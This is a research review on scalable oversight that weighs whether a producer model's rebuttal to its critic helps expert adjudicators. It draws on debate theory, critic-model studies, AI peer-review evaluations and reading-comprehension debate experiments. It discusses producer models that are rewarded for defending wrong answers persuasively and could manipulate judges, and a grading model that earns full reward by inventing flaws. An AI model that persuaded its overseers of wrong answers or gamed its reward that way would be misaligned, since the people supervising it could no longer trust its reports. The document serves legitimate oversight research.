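# Showing experts a model's rebuttal to its critic

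## A model, its critic and the expert who must decide

AI models now write proofs, programs and research reports that take a human expert hours or days to check. Having a second model look for mistakes can save some of that time. But the second model also makes mistakes, so when it objects, the expert still has to decide which model is right. It seems natural to let the first model answer its critic, as courts let defendants answer charges and journals let authors answer reviewers. Whether this helps the expert decide faster and more accurately is a question in scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check on their own.

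Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked language models to reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and had a separate AI judge look for errors. Across three runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the judge flagged 29 proofs. Three of these were of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, which concern sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where each number is the same multiple of the one before. The judge, which had Heath's classical English edition for comparison, flagged a missing case because Heath's proof covers both squares and cubes and Claude's covered only squares. But the statement Claude had to prove mentioned only squares. Two mathematically trained members of the research team read the proofs and the judge's error analysis. They sided with Claude on the three proofs of 9.9 and 9.10 and with the judge on the other 26.

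The two experts ruled without hearing from Claude. A one-line reply pointing out that the proposition is about squares would probably have settled those three disputes in a minute. But Claude could also have written replies in the other 26 disputes, where the judge was right. An expert convinced by all 29 replies would have done far worse than one who read none of them.

This matters because expert time is scarce. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to grade 39 AI solutions to ten research problems and collected at least two reports on each solution.

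### The parties and what they write

The producer is the model whose answer is in dispute, or the human author in scientific peer review. The critic is the model or reviewer that judges the answer and gives reasons, and the critique is its statement of what is wrong. A rebuttal is a reply to an opponent's argument, here mostly the producer's reply to the critique. A critique of a critique assesses whether the critique is sound. Either a third party or the producer can write one, though the producer's version is hardly different from a rebuttal. The adjudicator is the person who gives the final ruling. In debate experiments, the adjudicator is called the judge and is often another model.

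In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one model, the producer, answer a mathematics question set by another, the critic. The critic then criticised the answer, and the two argued for up to five turns each. A panel of other models voted on the dispute, and where the panel split, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science ruled. In one exchange, the producer had taken the square root of a sum of squared eigenvalues and called it the "trace norm". The critic pointed out that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, a different quantity, and the producer conceded the point in its rebuttal. Five of the six models on the panel ruled for the critic. GPT-3.5, the weakest of them, took the concession for a defence and ruled for the producer, on the ground that it had dealt with the objection by admitting the errors.

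An adjudicator can rule on the answer or on the critique, and the two rulings can differ. Marro and colleagues let their adjudicators rule that an answer was flawed but not in the way the critic alleged, and counted that ruling as a defeat for the critic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where a model learning to grade proofs could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaws it cited. The remedy was "meta-verification", in which a third party checks whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score.

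Most of the evidence comes from debate, in which two models argue opposing positions before a judge. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, presents consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person rates what a single model tells them. Researchers often assign the consultant its answer at random, as in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment on claims about COVID-19 in which a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the consultant defend its own answer, because a consultant arguing for an answer it would not endorse is a weak baseline for debate. A reported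 gain of debate over consultancy therefore depends a good deal on how the consultant's answer was chosen.

### What the expert sees

An expert who has to rule on a disputed answer might see any of these:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the critique
- the answer, the critique and the producer's rebuttal
- the answer, the critique and a third party's assessment of the critique

Even if a critique improves an expert's rulings, a rebuttal may not improve them further. The critique gives the expert a place to look. The rebuttal disputes the critique and comes from the producer, whose answer is at stake, so it can undo the gain as easily as add to it. A third party has no answer to defend, but it lacks the producer's knowledge of what a terse step was meant to do, and it has its own biases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers,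 an AI "meta-reviewer" that assessed individual criticisms was too lenient on those from AI reviewers and stricter on those from human ones.

Comparing debate with consultancy is complicated because debate adds both a second position and an exchange between the two sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy is due to refutation. Few studies include this control.

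Some arrangements fall between the entries on the list. *ProofLoom* (2026), a paper on turning research-level optimisation theory into machine-checkable proofs, has one human expert and one model rate each result separately. A second expert steps in only where the ratings conflict, and then reads both assessments. This saves expert time and gives the second expert two views, but it doesn't test a rebuttal because neither assessment was written in reply to the other.

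### The case for a rebuttal

The producer knows what it was trying to do. If the critic has misread a definition or skipped a line, the producer can say where, and the expert can check that one place. Marro and colleagues' instructions to adjudicators include an example: the critic claims that the answer never proved continuity, and the producer shows that it did so in line 3. A rebuttal can also supply what the answer left out. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees repeatedly complained that AI proofs treated routine parts with great care and then passed over the hardest step as following from "standard arguments". A producer that can spell out the step under challenge has told the expert something useful. (Under Marro and colleagues' rules the critic still wins such a dispute, since the answer as first written had the gap.)

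*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes a more general argument. It proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

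"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stops after the objection chooses Alaska, which is the wrong choice if the reply is true. A judge who knew nothing about passport services could not have found the reply alone, but can understand it once the second agent gives it.

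Irving and colleagues make this more exact with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. If H has to answer unaided, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a powerful model offers an answer x and H only checks it, the condition for success is ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is an x that H accepts, and the class is NP. With an opponent who may raise any critique y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer survives every critique. Adding a rebuttal z gives ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z), so every critique must have a reply that leads H to accept the answer. Each extra turn covers at least the problems that the previous one did, and most theorists believe it covers strictly more. With polynomially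 many turns, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

So in theory, a rebuttal extends what a limited judge can settle. The result assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge never misreads the final statement, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They also say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question in any given setting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considered this question and warned that a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer in debates over which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy does more good.

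For a single rebuttal, the 2018 claim implies that the producer should find it easy to refute a mistaken objection and hard to rebut a valid one, since that would mean defending a falsehood. Convincing rebuttals should therefore appear mostly where the critic is wrong.

### The case against

A rebuttal gives the expert more to read, and the expert has to keep the answer, the critique and the reply in mind together. Shah, Irpan and colleagues note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, that human judges reason well but have limited patience and attention. Irving and colleagues worried about debates so long that a person can check each step and still lose track of the overall argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) traces some of its human judges' errors to debates that even attentive judges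 found hard to follow.

A producer model that earns reward when people accept its answers has a reason to defend wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 AI judges wrong answers with and without a plausible explanation. An ordinary explanation cut the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and a deliberately persuasive one cut it by 12.5. Two of the 14 judges instead rejected more. The judges were models, and no critic had warned them, so the figures are weak evidence about how an expert would respond after reading a specific objection. They do suggest that asking a producer to explain rather than persuade offers little protection.

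Irving and colleagues considered removing the motive to defend an earlier misstatement by bringing in a new agent at every step. This would make the rebuttal somewhat more like a third party's assessment, but the judge would then have to score each statement separately, which may be harder than judging the whole exchange.

A format with exactly one rebuttal gives the model the last word, whether or not the critic has an answer. In Irving and colleagues' game, by contrast, the exchange continues until one side resigns because it believes it cannot change the judge's mind. If the rebuttal cites two-week passport service for a trip to Bali that is ten days away, the critic has no turn left to point out that the passport would arrive too late. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, asked whether rewarding models for winning would teach them to manipulate people, replied that one has to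 rely on the other debater to point it out. The other debater cannot do that for the final statement. That statement may also carry extra weight because of its position, since Shah and colleagues list recency effects, the pull of whatever a person saw last, among the biases likely to affect human raters. As a test, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements; if it still swings with each new one at the end, the debate is not working.

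Giving the critic another turn helps only if the critic can find the flaw. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that the original debate proposal treated a failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of it. That inference fails when the argument is too complicated for a judge to resolve.

### How selective a rebuttal has to be

In an invented example, a producer gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. The critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, which makes 240 valid objections and 175 mistaken ones. An expert who knows nothing else about these 415 disputes does best to side with the critic every time, and is right in 57.8% of them.

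Now the producer writes a rebuttal in each dispute. The expert rules for the producer if the rebuttal is convincing and for the critic otherwise. Suppose the 2018 claim holds, and the producer writes a convincing rebuttal to 60% of mistaken objections but only 15% of valid ones. The expert then accepts 105 right answers that would otherwise have been rejected, and wrongly accepts 36 bad ones. If the producer is instead convincing 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the expert accepts the same 105 right answers but also 144 bad ones.

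| How the expert rules | Correct rulings, of 415 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always with the critic | 240 | 0 | 175 | 57.8% |
| Follows rebuttals that convince for 60% of mistaken and 15% of valid objections | 309 | 36 | 70 | 74.5% |
| Follows rebuttals that convince for 60% of both | 201 | 144 | 70 | 48.4% |

The same producer, with the same success in defending its right answers, can raise accuracy by almost 17 points or lower it by more than nine, depending on how often it also defends wrong answers convincingly. Rebuttals help only if they convince more often when the objection is mistaken than when it is valid, and a small difference is not enough for an expert who simply follows them. If *a* is the share of mistaken objections that draw a convincing rebuttal and *b* is the share of valid ones that do, following rebuttals gains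 175*a* correct rulings and loses 240*b*. This raises accuracy when *a*/*b* is above 240/175, or about 1.37. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 45%, the expert would still do slightly better to ignore the producer.

The threshold rises as the critic improves, because a rebuttal then has fewer mistaken objections to correct and more valid ones to discredit wrongly. In Li and colleagues' study, 26 objections were valid and three were not, so a rebuttal would have had to be nearly nine times as likely to convince when the judge was mistaken as when the judge was right.

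The expert in the example is passive, but a real expert need not be. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges who treat a critic's speech as a claim to verify from judges who treat it as testimony to summarise, and the same distinction applies to rebuttals. An expert who reads "see line 3" and checks line 3 will find fewer bad rebuttals convincing, which lowers *b*. But checking takes time, and saving time was half the reason for showing the rebuttal.

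### How studies keep score

Accuracy, the share of rulings that are correct, counts both kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training, false acceptance (ruling that a wrong answer is right) is worse because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. In the invented example, even the helpful rebuttal raises false acceptances from none to 36. Whether rescuing 105 answers justifies that increase depends on how answers are used after the expert accepts them.

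Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong. Shah and colleagues see a risk that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation with the answer will come to defer every time. When a producer and a critic disagree, the expert can over-rely on the critic and reject good answers, or over-rely on the producer and accept bad ones.

Macro-F1 measures how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers, giving the two classes equal weight. For each class, F1 is 2*h*/(2*h* + *m* + *f*), where *h* is the number of answers in the class that the judge identified, *m* the number the judge missed, and *f* the number the judge put in the class by mistake. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the two F1 scores. Elasky and colleagues prefer it to accuracy because accuracy rewards a judge who gives the same verdict every time. The indiscriminate rebuttals improved the expert's macro-F1 but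 lowered accuracy. The expert who always sides with the critic has an F1 of 0.73 on wrong answers and zero on right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.37, whereas the expert who follows the rebuttals has a macro-F1 of 0.48.

Confidence is a judge's own estimate of how likely they are to be right. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the rulings they make with 80% confidence are correct. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares judges' views before and after the exchange, which can reveal judges who started out wrong, stayed wrong and became more confident.

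The last measure is minutes per ruling. In Marro and colleagues' study, people ruled on 186 claims, including those from preliminary experiments, and spent about 90 person-hours on the work. If those hours cover all 186 claims, each ruling took roughly half an hour. Five extra minutes of reading per dispute would have added more than 15 hours, enough time to rule on about 30 more claims.

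## What a critique achieves with no reply

A rebuttal has to help people do better than they do with only the answer and the critique. Experiments since 2022 have measured that baseline, first with paid labellers reading summaries and later with scientists reading papers in their own fields.

### More real flaws and more false ones

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), paid labellers listed everything wrong with short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. Some labellers worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, along with the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt any of them. For one set of summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot and had recorded what it was. Labellers who saw critiques found the planted flaw 45%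 of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone.

The writers of these misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 71% of the objections from labellers who saw critiques and 73% from those who didn't, so the critiques hardly made the labellers less reliable. But labellers who saw critiques raised more objections. The average number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the acceptance rates imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

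Every summary in this comparison had a flaw, so the result doesn't show how often a critique turns people against a good answer. When labellers reviewed model-written summaries, critiques raised the share that drew any objection from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had established which of those summaries deserved the criticism, and Saunders and colleagues pointed out that, without a planted flaw to check against, they could not distinguish a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one. An expert adjudicator has the same difficulty, and a rebuttal ought to ease it.

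In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a critic built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported far more bugs that did not exist or did not matter. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one.

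Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced reviews that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than contractors produced when working alone. People can therefore filter out some false objections without hearing from the producer, and a rebuttal has to help them filter out more.

One experiment by McAleese and colleagues put contractors in nearly the same position as the adjudicator. They ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic alleged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of this gap must come from selection, because the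 first group contained only answers the critic had flagged. Some of the rest could come from contractors believing invented problems, since nobody checked their rulings against known errors.

McAleese and colleagues thought a single critique might be much weaker than an interactive procedure such as debate, but in a later experiment with AI judges, a single critique did as well as a full debate. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it also noted that the model had been trained on quite short answers.

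### How often experts reject a criticism

The best evidence about specialists, as opposed to labellers and contractors, comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The research team recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, and matched them to 82 Nature-family papers in their own subfields. It split the reviews of these papers into 2,960 criticisms, each aimed at one aspect of a paper. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web.

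The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated, and had to mark it incorrect if they had even a slight doubt. If it passed, they rated its significance on a three-level scale. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
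|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the combined measure (p = 0.009), although the top-rated human made fewer mistakes. The rules probably helped the AI reviewers, who were told to raise at most five points and only significant ones, while the human reviewers could raise as many as they liked. A reviewer who leaves out small points will have a higher share of important ones, though the research team regards the cap as a handicap for the AI reviewers. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI because their survey form labelled them.

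About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct. Some came from reading the authors' code. One scientist was impressed by this and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes so much time.

The share of criticisms that are correct matters most for a rebuttal. Counting every rating separately, the scientists marked the AI reviewers' criticisms correct 1,166 times and incorrect 211 times, so an editor who accepted them all would be right about 85% of the time. By the same arithmetic as in the invented example, an editor who followed convincing rebuttals would do better only if rebuttals were more than 5.5 times as likely to convince the editor when the criticism was mistaken as when it was correct. For the top-rated human reviewers, whose criticisms were marked correct 1,066 times and incorrect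 73 times, the ratio would have to be nearly 15.

The scientists did not always agree on which criticisms were mistaken. Two of them independently rated each of 908 criticisms, and they agreed on correctness for 85.8%, on significance for 59.9% and on evidence for 88.0%. The figure for correctness is less reassuring than it looks. The scientists rated nearly nine in ten criticisms correct, so two of them could agree most of the time and still disagree about which ones were wrong. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.28 for correctness. (The research team prefers Gwet's AC1, which lopsided ratings distort less and which came out at 0.82.)

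For criticisms from AI reviewers alone, kappa was higher, at 0.47. But if both scientists rejected criticisms at similar rates, even a kappa of 0.47 implies that fewer than 40% of the AI criticisms rejected by at least one scientist were rejected by both. So if a rebuttal persuades one scientist to reject a criticism they had accepted, a second scientist may well agree with the original decision to accept it.

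Asking another AI model to decide doesn't solve this. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, about as often as they matched each other, but a rater who called every criticism correct would have matched them about as often. The research team also built a benchmark on 78 papers in which an AI rater scores the reviews. The AI rater passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests, while the scientists passed 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the figures were much closer, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The benchmark used a newer version of the reviewing software, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a third party assessing critiques could easily favour some critics over others.

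### Mistakes that an author could correct

The scientists saw no replies from the authors. The journals' published review files contain them, but the research team removed them and passed on only the reviewers' first-round criticisms. The results are therefore a baseline with no rebuttal. Giving half of the raters the authors' replies from these files would allow a direct comparison for the human reviewers' criticisms.

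The scientists' written comments give some idea of what replies could do. The research team sorted 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types, six of which appear below. The last column is an inference from the descriptions, not a finding of the study.

| What the AI reviewer did | Comments | Could the author's reply correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Said something was missing that the paper contained | 37 | Yes, by saying where it is |
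| Cited evidence that appeared after the manuscript | 9 | Yes, by pointing to the dates |
| Treated normal practice in the field as a fault | 54 | Partly, if the expert knows the field or trusts the author |
| Made excessive or out-of-scope demands | 46 | Less clearly, since the dispute is about importance |
| Was vague, wordy or unclear about what to change | 24 | Rarely, since there is little to refute |
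| Repeated another AI reviewer's point | 28 | No |

Claude Opus 4.5 made the first kind of mistake with a paper on future air quality in China. It objected that the paper did not correct for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution. The scientist replied that lines 489–496 describe such a correction. The authors could have written the same reply, which anyone can check in a minute, and saved the scientist the search. The same applies when a model misses a supplementary file. The research team attributes such oversights to limited memory. A model that has to read many files summarises the earlier ones to make room and loses details.

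Disputes about a field's customs are harder to judge. One of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle-physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the information was missing but explained that CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keeps it internally and does not expect authors to publish it. The paper's authors could have given the same explanation, but an adjudicator from another field could not easily check it, and anyone who had documented a paper badly would also have reason to say that everyone does it this way.

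When a critic exaggerates a minor point, there is even less to check. The author can reply that the point doesn't matter, but that is an opinion from someone with a stake in the outcome, and the scientists agreed on significance only about 60% of the time. A useful reply would have to include a fact, such as that leaving out the disputed data does not change the result.

Repetition causes a different problem, because the same objection from three AI reviewers can look like three independent judgments. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from different human reviewers. One reply could answer all the copies, but only if someone groups them first.

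Of the 260 comments, 46 fall into the two types that a reply could clearly correct, and 100 fall into the two types about field customs and excessive demands. These counts are not error rates, because commenting was optional. The scientists had also spotted all of these mistakes without a reply. A reply would do most for accuracy when a scientist accepted a false criticism because they never found the passage that answered it, but such cases would not appear in the comments.

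The research team has since released a reviewing tool with a mode that lets authors challenge a criticism, which the AI then either defends or concedes. The tool's benchmark results cover its criticisms but not these exchanges.

### Time, and where the expert looks

The scientists spent 469 hours on 3,868 ratings, or about seven minutes each, with two people rating 908 of the 2,960 criticisms. The study also gives an average of three hours per paper, which works out at about five minutes per rating. These times are low partly because each scientist could spread the reading of one paper over some 35 criticisms. An expert settling a single dispute would not have that saving, and Marro and colleagues' adjudicators needed about half an hour per ruling. At seven minutes a rating, a rebuttal that takes one minute to read adds about a seventh to the work unless it also saves some searching.

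There is little evidence that critiques alone make people faster. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques barely changed how long labellers took. If anything, labellers took slightly longer because they had more objections to write down. However, people may find the work easier. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts. They tried this on one paper that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique without a score, and four researchers then rated the paper from the critique. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, including two who chose to consult the paper as well. Three thought it improved their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought it made their work worse and worried that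 the critique might be biased.

The four gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. ICLR's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the four's scores near the borderline. They also warn that a detailed critique can influence people by which issues it selects and how it presents them.

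This is plausible, but the trial can't establish it. It covered one paper, and none of the four participants rated that paper without the critique. ICLR's reviewers were different people, and their scores date from after the authors' response, which can itself move scores. Four people who work from the same critique will also tend to agree more than four who each start from the paper. The trial included no author response, so we don't know whether one would have widened the spread again.

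The earlier experiments also fit the explanation that people seem more willing to check what the critic gives them than to look for what it left out. In Saunders and colleagues' study, labellers who had a model's help took most of their objections from it and edited only 15.3% of those they used. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

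A rebuttal would probably not help an expert notice a flaw that the critic missed. It answers the critic's points, so both the critique and the rebuttal direct the expert's attention elsewhere, and the producer gains nothing by mentioning the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could detect flaws in summaries that the critiques left out, so the absence of criticism is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

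Asking the critic to check its own work may not help either. In a side test, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT assess its own critique. It found no faults, although it had found at least one in each of the four human reviews.

### Answers with known errors

To find out whether a rebuttal helps, researchers need to know which critiques are right, and the scientists' disagreements show how hard this is to settle afterwards. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, in which experts have already marked or described many of the errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. In one dataset, experts judged every sentence of answers about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language.

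Recchia and colleagues built the datasets because most oversight experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. Such experiments miss cases where the verdict is correct but the flaws cited for it are invented, the problem that meta-verification addressed in DeepSeekMath-V2. The datasets also show how much room there can be to help experts. On medical questions chosen to be hard for models, a clinician working alone correctly described the error in 34.4% of flawed answers, while the best model did so in 80.4%.

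A test of rebuttals could start with a critic that objects to both correct and flawed solutions. Researchers would compare each objection with the experts' notes, ask the model that wrote the solution to reply, and have other experts rule with and without the reply. They could then count the mistaken objections the reply helped these experts dismiss and the flawed solutions it led them to accept, and check whether they had found the real error.

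The programming dataset, Python650, comes closest to such a test. It contains arguments for and against proposed programs, together with experts' explanations of what is wrong with the faulty arguments. Some of these arguments reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and people and models both struggle with them. The best model correctly explained what was wrong in 40.1% of cases and a human expert in 26.4%, against 76.8% and 59.6% in the main test on faulty arguments. (Experts often disagreed about these cases too, so some of the difficulty may lie in the reference explanations.)

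These arguments matter because a producer can correctly rebut a critique even when its own answer is wrong. Suppose a program fails in its last loop, but the critic blames the first. The producer can show that the first loop works, and an expert who then considers the matter settled will accept a broken program.

A correct answer can also come with a weak defence. The 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws* notes that a model may get an answer right by recognising patterns it cannot put into words. Its example is predicting the next word of a document, where the most likely word may be harder to defend than a less likely one. Such a model would write weak replies even to mistaken critiques, and an expert who expects a good answer to come with a good defence would reject the correct answer.

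The datasets have limits for this purpose. Python650 presents one argument at a time, so researchers would have to write or generate the replies. People or models planted many of the flaws, and these may be easier or harder to defend than the mistakes a producer makes by itself. Recchia and colleagues found that models from 2024 and 2025 matched or beat their estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. A stronger critic might now make so few mistaken objections that a rebuttal would have little to correct. Researchers would then need harder problems or a deliberately weaker critic.

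## Counter-arguments on reading-comprehension questions

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at New York University and elsewhere ran experiments in which human judges read replies as well as opening arguments. All the experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The judges were freelancers, crowdworkers and students rather than experts, and the AI debaters in the later experiments are weak by today's standards. But one study asked the same judges to rule before and after reading counter-arguments, which is close to asking an expert to rule before and after reading a rebuttal.

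### One argument for each answer

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with arguments that had no replies. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers, half of them wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts, or snippets, from the story. For each judge who chose the answer they had defended, writers earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

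The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story for each question. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the snippets for both answers, and in a third they saw the arguments as well. Workers rotated through the three conditions but never judged the same question twice.

The snippets made judges faster and more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the best decoy. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets, and 71.7% with the snippets and arguments. They also did best on the remaining questions with the snippets and no arguments. The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with the snippets, and 57 with the snippets and arguments.

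Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 used the arguments, while 21 ignored them from the start or gave up on them after finding them misleading. Neither group was reliably more accurate than the other. Parrish and colleagues suspected the problem was that each writer had argued for one answer without responding to the case for the other, so nobody pointed out the flaws in misleading arguments. They suggested that debate might need counter-arguments to be useful.

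### The same judges before and after

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding a second round. They asked professional writers to write a counter-argument to each existing argument. The writers had to respond to that argument rather than only make a new case for the other answer, and they could add their own snippets. They again earned more for persuading judges to choose a wrong answer.

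One question was about what an alien ship is most concerned with. The right answer is delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that the ship's masters want the passengers undamaged, as bounty hunters typically would. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it quoted the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

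The right answer also received a counter-argument, whose writer called the case for that answer deceptive because it hid the masters' ill intent, and quoted a phrase about rabbits in a snare. This shows only that the ship is a trap, which is compatible with either answer, though it sounds damning.

The researchers recruited 32 freelance judges, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In the main experiment, the judges had up to five minutes with the story for each ruling, long enough to search it but not to read it all. They ruled once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the control condition, judges also ruled twice but had only the story and the snippets.

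Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with the middle position for abstaining. Under the first bonus scheme, it paid to abstain when a judge was less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, and several said they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side. The researchers then changed the bonuses to raise the threshold to 75%.

| What judges saw besides the story | Abstaining pays below | Correct, first ruling | Correct, second ruling | Wrong, first ruling | Wrong, second ruling |
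|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets and arguments | 60% | 72.8% | 72.2% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| Snippets only | 60% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Snippets and arguments | 75% | 60.6% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Snippets only | 75% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |

Under the stricter scheme, judges who read the counter-arguments gave 4.1 points more correct rulings than before, and no more wrong ones. Judges in the control group, who read no arguments, improved by 3.4 points, also by turning abstentions into correct rulings. They apparently improved because they had another chance to search the story and look at any new snippets. Subtracting their gain leaves 0.7 points for the counter-arguments. Under the first scheme, the same subtraction gives a loss of 0.6 points. When the researchers left out abstentions, they found that neither the arguments nor the second round had a significant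 effect on accuracy.

Any before-and-after test of a rebuttal needs a control like this. An expert who judges an answer again after reading the producer's reply has also had more time with the answer, and might have caught an error from the extra time alone.

The counter-arguments also took time to read. In the pilot, judges read the arguments before they could open the story. The 16 best judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments, 56 seconds on the counter-arguments and 117 seconds on the story. If these medians can be added, the counter-arguments lengthened the work by about 30%.

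Poor writing doesn't explain the result. Members of the research team read four of the stories and found that 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers engaged with what they were meant to answer, as did 85% of those for wrong answers. They also scored each text out of ten against the best case they could imagine. Counter-arguments averaged 7.9 for right answers and 7.1 for wrong ones, a wider gap than between the opening arguments, which averaged 7.5 and 7.2. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues proposed, one would expect a gap in this direction. But the raters had read the whole story, and the judges may not have been able to see the difference.

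The choice of questions may explain part of it. Some were about a story's mood or required interpretation, and the raters thought both answers were defensible, so no reply could settle these questions by citing a fact.

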